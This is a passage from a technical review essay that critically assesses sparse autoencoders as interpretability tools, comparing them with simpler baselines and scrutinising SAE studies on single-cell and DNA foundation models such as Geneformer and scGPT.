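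Jørgensen and Hansen consider SAE steering useful for checking what a feature means, but they don't recommend it for products because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mixed record to differences between tasks. SAEs lose on tasks where the concept is specified in advance, such as detecting dogs or making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. They do better when the task is to find the concepts, because they supply a long list of candidates without anyone having to think of them.

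One such task is hypothesis generation. Suppose a social scientist wants to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE trained on representations of the headlines gives thousands of features, and the scientist can look for those that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. On news headlines, the features included protests, economic inequality and questions about how to do something. In speeches to the US Congress, they included tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of Congress for doing nothing. The concepts are familiar, but the scientist learns which of them predict the outcome, such as clicks or the party of a speaker.

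A long list of candidate hypotheses also includes many false ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAEs with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. A hypothesis that holds on headlines the researcher hasn't used yet is useful even if the feature behind it isn't a real unit of the language model. Using SAEs this way avoids many of the problems of identifiability and stability.

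SAEs have also helped researchers find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could separate the two using punctuation. They removed such differences before running the main comparison, which helped the linear classifier as well. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how useful SAEs were for finding faults in the data.

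But simpler methods can lead to some of these discoveries too. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with a score of 0.82 and responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier, trained on the same labels, on 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the same fault in the dataset by looking at the classifier's top examples.

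A supervised classifier can reveal an unexpected pattern, as long as the pattern is related to the labels. But it gives only one direction, which may mix several patterns that an SAE can separate. When Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both methods exposed many wrong labels. On the mislabeled sentences, a single SAE feature was right considerably more often than the classifier.

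Simpler methods have also proved to be strong baselines for two of the best-known SAE successes. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well for separating professions from gender, and that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in Anthropic's test with a hidden objective. He still thinks SAEs are useful when nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted concept. Another participant in the same discussion said that SAEs, like clustering, are a useful way to get ideas about a model, but that it was unclear whether they produce better ideas than methods that only use the model's inputs and outputs.

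### Did genomics settle the same dispute?

Critics have a good case that SAE research adopted the method before comparing it with alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the field and found few studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and the baselines in those studies varied in quality. Most evaluations had measured reconstruction or similar proxies for usefulness. But genomics also adopted factorization before testing it broadly. Liebermeister applied ICA to yeast data in 2002, and Saelens and colleagues published their broad comparison of methods against known gene regulation 16 years later.

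That comparison could settle part of the dispute because decades of experiments on bacteria and yeast had produced known answers, independent of factorization, to check the results against. It gave defenders of factorization evidence that the method was useful for exploration, rather than just examples of interesting factors. Biologists already had differential expression for questions with labels, so factorization could be worth using without outperforming it on those questions.

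Researchers in genomics still disagree about deep models of perturbation, but they now expect new models to be compared with simple linear baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) introduces another deep model and compares it with other methods, including the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

Defenders of SAEs are right that tests on known concepts don't measure how well a method finds unknown ones. Measuring that directly is hard because there is no list of a language model's concepts to check the results against. Hypothesis generation offers a partial substitute, because hypotheses can be checked against clicks and votes, which don't depend on the SAE. Researchers could give the same headlines to an SAE, a clustering method and a language model that reads them directly, allow each the same number of hypotheses,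 and count how many predict clicks on new headlines.

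## What happened when sparse autoencoders were applied to single-cell models?

Interpretability and gene expression analysis overlap most when SAEs are trained on neural networks that learn from gene expression instead of text. Biologists have spent decades recording which genes work together and what happens when they silence one. These records give researchers a partial list of the concepts an SAE might find, which they lack for language models, so they can check the SAE's results against it.

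The single-cell foundation models Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene expression data from tens of millions of cells. They treat a cell as a text and its genes as tokens, so each activation vector corresponds to one gene in one cell. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by expression, while scGPT receives the expression values. The individual dimensions of these vectors are as hard to interpret as a language model's, but a researcher can list the genes on which a sparse autoencoder feature is most active and read that list much like the top genes of a metagene.

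### An atlas of two models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, with 32 features active at each position.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions | 1,152 | 512 |
| Cells used for the SAEs | 2,000 from a leukemia cell line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
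| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Variance explained | 77–85% | 86–94% |
| Annotated features, by layer | 45–59% | 29–34% |

A feature counts as annotated if its 20 most active genes pass an enrichment test for at least one entry in five biological databases. In Geneformer, 59% of features were annotated in the first layer. The share fell to 45% by the middle of the network, rose to 56%, and was 47% in the last layer. Kendiukhov interprets this as a progression from basic molecular machinery to abstract computation and back to recognizable cell functions.

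The high rate near the input may have a simpler explanation. Geneformer starts from a learned vector for each gene, and related genes may already have similar vectors, so an SAE could find annotated features before the network has computed much. Training the same SAEs on a Geneformer with its trained gene vectors but otherwise random weights would test this, as Heap and colleagues did for language models. The atlas does not include this control.

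To test whether the features affect the network's output, Kendiukhov chose 50 richly annotated features in one of Geneformer's later layers and set each to zero in 200 cells. A feature's specificity is the average change in the output at genes with its annotation, divided by the average change at all other genes. The median specificity was 2.36, and 60% of the features had a specificity above 2.

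A specificity above 1 is not surprising, however, because a feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is most active, and zeroing the feature directly changes only the positions where it is active. A fair control would subtract a random vector of the same length at the same positions. The highest specificity, 114.5, comes mostly from a tiny denominator, since the output changed by −0.208 at the annotated genes and by +0.002 elsewhere. Zeroing a feature for the mitotic spindle, which separates chromosomes during cell division, changed the output by −2.799 at its annotated genes and by −0.367 elsewhere. This effect on the annotated genes was 13 times that of the feature with the highest specificity, but the specificity was only 7.6.

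In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the missing original expression values, which were replaced with the same value for every gene. That may be right, but it leaves the Geneformer result unreplicated in a second model.

### Superposition and the number of concepts

Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible to SVD", the matrix operation behind PCA, and says this confirms massive superposition. A feature counted as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the 50 leading singular axes of its layer.

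This test does not show that the features lie outside the space that SVD spans, because the 1,152 axes together span the whole activation space. Even a feature within the span of the first 50 axes can fail to match any one of them. For example, an equal mixture of three of those axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with each.

Hardly any features could have passed the 0.7 cosine threshold. If feature directions are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1. Since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, at most two features can pass for each axis, so the 50 axes allow at most 100 of a layer's 4,608 features, or about 2%. SAE directions are not exactly perpendicular, but the average absolute cosine between them was only about 0.04. A dictionary of random directions would have looked even more "invisible". The result shows that SAE features are not the leading principal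 components, which is a much weaker claim than that they are invisible.

The total of 82,525 features needs similar caution because it depends on the dictionary width Kendiukhov chose. Each dictionary has four times as many features as its layer has dimensions. Eighteen dictionaries of 4,608 features make 82,944, and subtracting 419 dead ones leaves 82,525. Kendiukhov describes this as at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1, but within any one layer the ratio is at most 4 to 1.

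Adding up features across layers also counts some concepts more than once, because the network can carry the same concept in a different direction from one layer to the next. In Kendiukhov's atlas, at least 97% of features had a strong statistical association with some feature several layers later. Kendiukhov argues that features are specific to their layer because only 2% to 3% have a close match in the next layer's dictionary, but this comparison can miss concepts whose direction changes. The 2% to 3% also needs a baseline, since two SAEs trained on the same layer of a language model can share less than half of their features.

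### Silencing 48 regulators

The most important experiment in the atlas used cells in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time. Kendiukhov selected 100 of these genes, including 48 that encode transcription factors. For each one, the test worked as follows:

1. Run 20 cells with the silenced gene through Geneformer and encode one layer's activations with the SAE.
2. Compare each feature's activations with those at 100,000 positions from untreated cells. A feature responds if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough.
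3. If the gene encodes a transcription factor, test whether the top genes of the responding features include more of its known targets than chance would allow. The targets come from TRRUST, a database of regulators and the genes they control.

Silencing 92 of the 100 genes changed at least one feature, so the features are sensitive to changes in the cell. But the response matched the targets of only three of the 48 transcription factors (6%). Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success and reports the failure as the paper's central finding.

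One possible reason was that a single leukemia cell line uses too few regulators for an SAE to learn about them. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on an equal mixture of leukemia cells and cells from other tissues. In the same layer, five of the 48 transcription factors passed, none of them among the original three. Neither result is clearly better than chance. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect 2.4 to pass, and five or more would pass about 9% of the time.

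The test was also not very sensitive. An average of 2.54 features responded to each silenced gene, so there were only about 50 top genes to search for a regulator's targets.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control which. The test doesn't distinguish well between these two kinds of learning. Geneformer receives expression data from cells in which the regulator has been silenced, so the regulator's targets may already have changed. If those targets usually rise and fall together, a feature for that group would respond even if the network had learned nothing about the regulator. A network could therefore pass without causal knowledge, and a failure doesn't show that causal knowledge in particular is missing.

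### Tracing effects from feature to feature

A more direct approach is to intervene inside the network and compare the effects with those in real cells. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) set features in one layer to zero and recorded which features changed in later layers. Each sufficiently large and consistent change counts as an edge from the zeroed feature to the one that changed. Some edges resemble known biology, such as one from a DNA repair feature to a feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the spindle.

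Among Geneformer's edges where both features had annotations, 53% joined features that shared at least one. The figure for scGPT was also 53%, and Kendiukhov suggests that this reflects how biological knowledge is organized. But the scGPT SAEs had been trained on several tissues. When Geneformer's SAEs were too, its figure rose to 69%, so the two models differ in the closer comparison. With the multi-tissue SAEs, Geneformer's figure was nearly the same for leukemia cells and cells from other tissues. Kendiukhov reasonably concludes that it depends on the dictionary and not on the cells.

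The edges were poor predictors of what happens in real cells. Kendiukhov turned them into predictions about pairs of genes and checked 282,250 of these against gene-silencing data. The predicted direction of the effect was right for 56.4% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.04. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responding genes than expected, but about 30 would reach that threshold by chance.

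That study started from the 30 best-annotated features in each of several layers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) instead traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in one layer of Geneformer. A few were hubs with far more edges than the rest, and eight of the top 20 hubs had no annotation.

The paper describes the circuit as dominated by unannotated hubs, but 46% of all the traced features had no annotation, so twenty chosen at random would include about nine unannotated ones. Hubs are therefore no less likely to be annotated than other features. They may also have unusually large activations, since zeroing a feature with a large activation changes more of the vector.

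The result still matters because any analysis that starts from labelled features leaves out nearly half of the dictionary, including many of the features with the widest effects. Such an analysis can also make a network look more biologically organized than it is, because two features with dozens of annotations each are likely to share one. The 53% therefore describes edges that start from unusually well-labelled features, and the median specificity of 2.36 has the same limitation.

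The exhaustive study also amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If these features drove maturation, amplifying them should make the model's output for an immature cell look more mature. The three features in the last layer did this in every cell tested, but nine of the 14 made the output look less mature on average. All the shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity, but they still show that a feature can track maturity without promoting it.

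### Simulated cells with known programs

For real cells, the true programs are unknown. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated cells with 20,000 genes and 100 programs. Each program's activity first shifted with the batch, to imitate technical variation, and then switched on or off depending on the cell type. A gene's expression was the sum of the programs connected to it. Schuster compressed the simulated cells with an ordinary autoencoder, trained SAEs on the compressed vectors, and looked for the factor that correlated most strongly with each hidden quantity. The table shows the results for compression to 150 dimensions:

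| Hidden quantity | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program activity after batch and cell-type effects | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Program activity after batch effects only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Original program activity | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Batch effects | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The SAE was barely better than PCA at recovering the programs as they appear in the expression data, and worse than all three older methods at recovering their original activity. Yet the comparison favored the SAE, because it has thousands of features from which to pick the best match. It also represented the batch effects well, so a clear, consistent feature could still reflect a technical effect. Schuster concludes that SAEs are no better than simple baselines for recovering known variables, and sees their value in finding unknown features and in steering.

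Schuster then built scFeatureLens, a tool that names features automatically. For each feature, it compares the cells in the top 1% of activations with cells where the feature is off, finds the genes whose predicted expression differs, and tests those genes against GO terms. Schuster applied it to bone marrow cells and a smaller model called multiDGD, which represents each cell with 20 numbers. The tool found terms for 82% of the live features.

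Those features had an average of about 95 terms each, too many to serve as a name. The threshold was a p-value of 0.01, and the results included 2,499 different terms. Without a correction for multiple testing, about 25 of 2,499 terms would pass by chance for each feature. Comparing cells where a feature is on with all kinds of cells where it is off also picks up differences between cell types, even those unrelated to the feature.

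The same pipeline recovered all 2,499 terms when applied to Geneformer, but the individual features were very different. When Schuster matched the two models' features as closely as possible by their terms, the average similarity of the pairs was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two dictionaries can therefore have very different features even when every term is recovered.

### What an immunologist could interpret

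Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, tried to find the genes that turn a feature on. They took a cell in which the feature was active and found the most similar cells in which it was off. Then they replaced one gene's expression at a time with its value from a similar cell and measured how much the feature's activation fell. Because this intervenes on the input, it doesn't identify genes that differ between the two groups of cells unless they affect the feature.

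One study applied sparse autoencoders to scGPT and to scVI, an older and smaller model. An immunologist examined 20 SAE features and 20 individual neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, and some had clear meanings, such as the presentation of foreign peptides by immune cells. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an enrichment test yielded an interpretation. These proportions are rough because the study used one expert and 20 features per model.

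Claye and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on two collections of immune cells and matched features between them. The features matched more closely for scVI than for scGPT, perhaps because the scGPT inputs for the two collections had only 250 genes in common. In one matched pair, the features shared none of their ten most important genes, so comparing gene names alone would have missed the match, but both sets of genes pointed to metallothioneins, a family of proteins that bind metals.

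As with language models, the SAE features gave no real advantage for predicting known labels. A cell type classifier reached an accuracy of 0.86 with the features and 0.87 with the original activations. For the three phases of the cell cycle, the accuracies were 0.49 and 0.48.

### DNA models and anecdotal evidence

Other networks take the DNA sequence itself as input. Some of their features are easier to check, because many transcription factors bind to short, recognizable sequences called motifs. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* (2025) trained SAEs on early layers of Borzoi, which predicts gene activity from DNA, and linked features to hundreds of known motifs. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to Evo2, a language model for DNA, and found that SAE features matched human genome annotations better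 than the raw activations did in 42 of 55 tests. Training the SAE on several species and longer stretches of DNA improved the matches.

Both results are encouraging, but the number of successes is hard to interpret without knowing how many features matched nothing and how many would have matched a motif if the DNA had been shuffled.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, found this problem across genomics. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its output agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and under 3% tested an interpretation in the laboratory. Most reported one to three successes and no failures.

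They then tested five methods, none of them SAEs, for finding the parts of a DNA sequence that matter to a prediction. For the transcription factor CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, all five usually found at least part of the binding site. For SP1 and TBP, whose binding sites lie in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, the methods nearly always missed the site, though it was still easy to pick out a few good examples.

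Zhou, Huang and Li recommend using several methods, including negative controls, and reporting the whole distribution of scores. For laboratory tests, they recommend choosing the targets at random across the range of scores and registering them in advance. Kendiukhov follows part of this advice in the atlas by setting a criterion for the silencing test and reporting that Geneformer did not meet it. But the ablation test used only richly annotated features, and the atlas lists the ten with the highest specificity.

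### Dictionary, network or database?

When no feature matches a regulator's targets, there are at least three possible reasons. The network may not represent the targets as a group. It may do so, but the SAE may fail to isolate that representation, for example by splitting it across several features or leaving it in the reconstruction error. Or the database may be wrong about the targets. Kendiukhov acknowledges that TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships, and a regulator may control different genes in leukemia cells than in the cells where biologists studied it.

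Kendiukhov blames the network, because training the SAE on more tissues hardly helped. But that experiment changed only the SAE's training data, not its width, type or number of active features. Eight transcription factors passed with one SAE and failed with the other, although the network, the silenced cells and the database were identical. Those eight differences must come from the dictionary or from chance. For the 40 that failed with both, any of the three explanations is possible.

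Two further tests on the same cells would help to separate them:

| Do the known targets stand out in the measured expression? | Can a classifier find them from Geneformer's full activations? | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not informative | The database, or too few cells |
| Yes | No | The network |
| Yes | Yes | The dictionary |

The classifier would learn from some of a regulator's targets and have to find the rest. It should also beat a classifier trained on the measured expression alone, since otherwise it may only be using information already in the input.

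The first check should be whether a regulator's known targets stand out in the measured expression when it is silenced. Silencing a regulator also changes the expression of many genes it does not control directly, as deleting BaeR did in *E. coli*, and these changes can obscure the real targets. If the known targets don't stand out in the measured data, then three passes out of 48 are not evidence against either Geneformer or its SAE.
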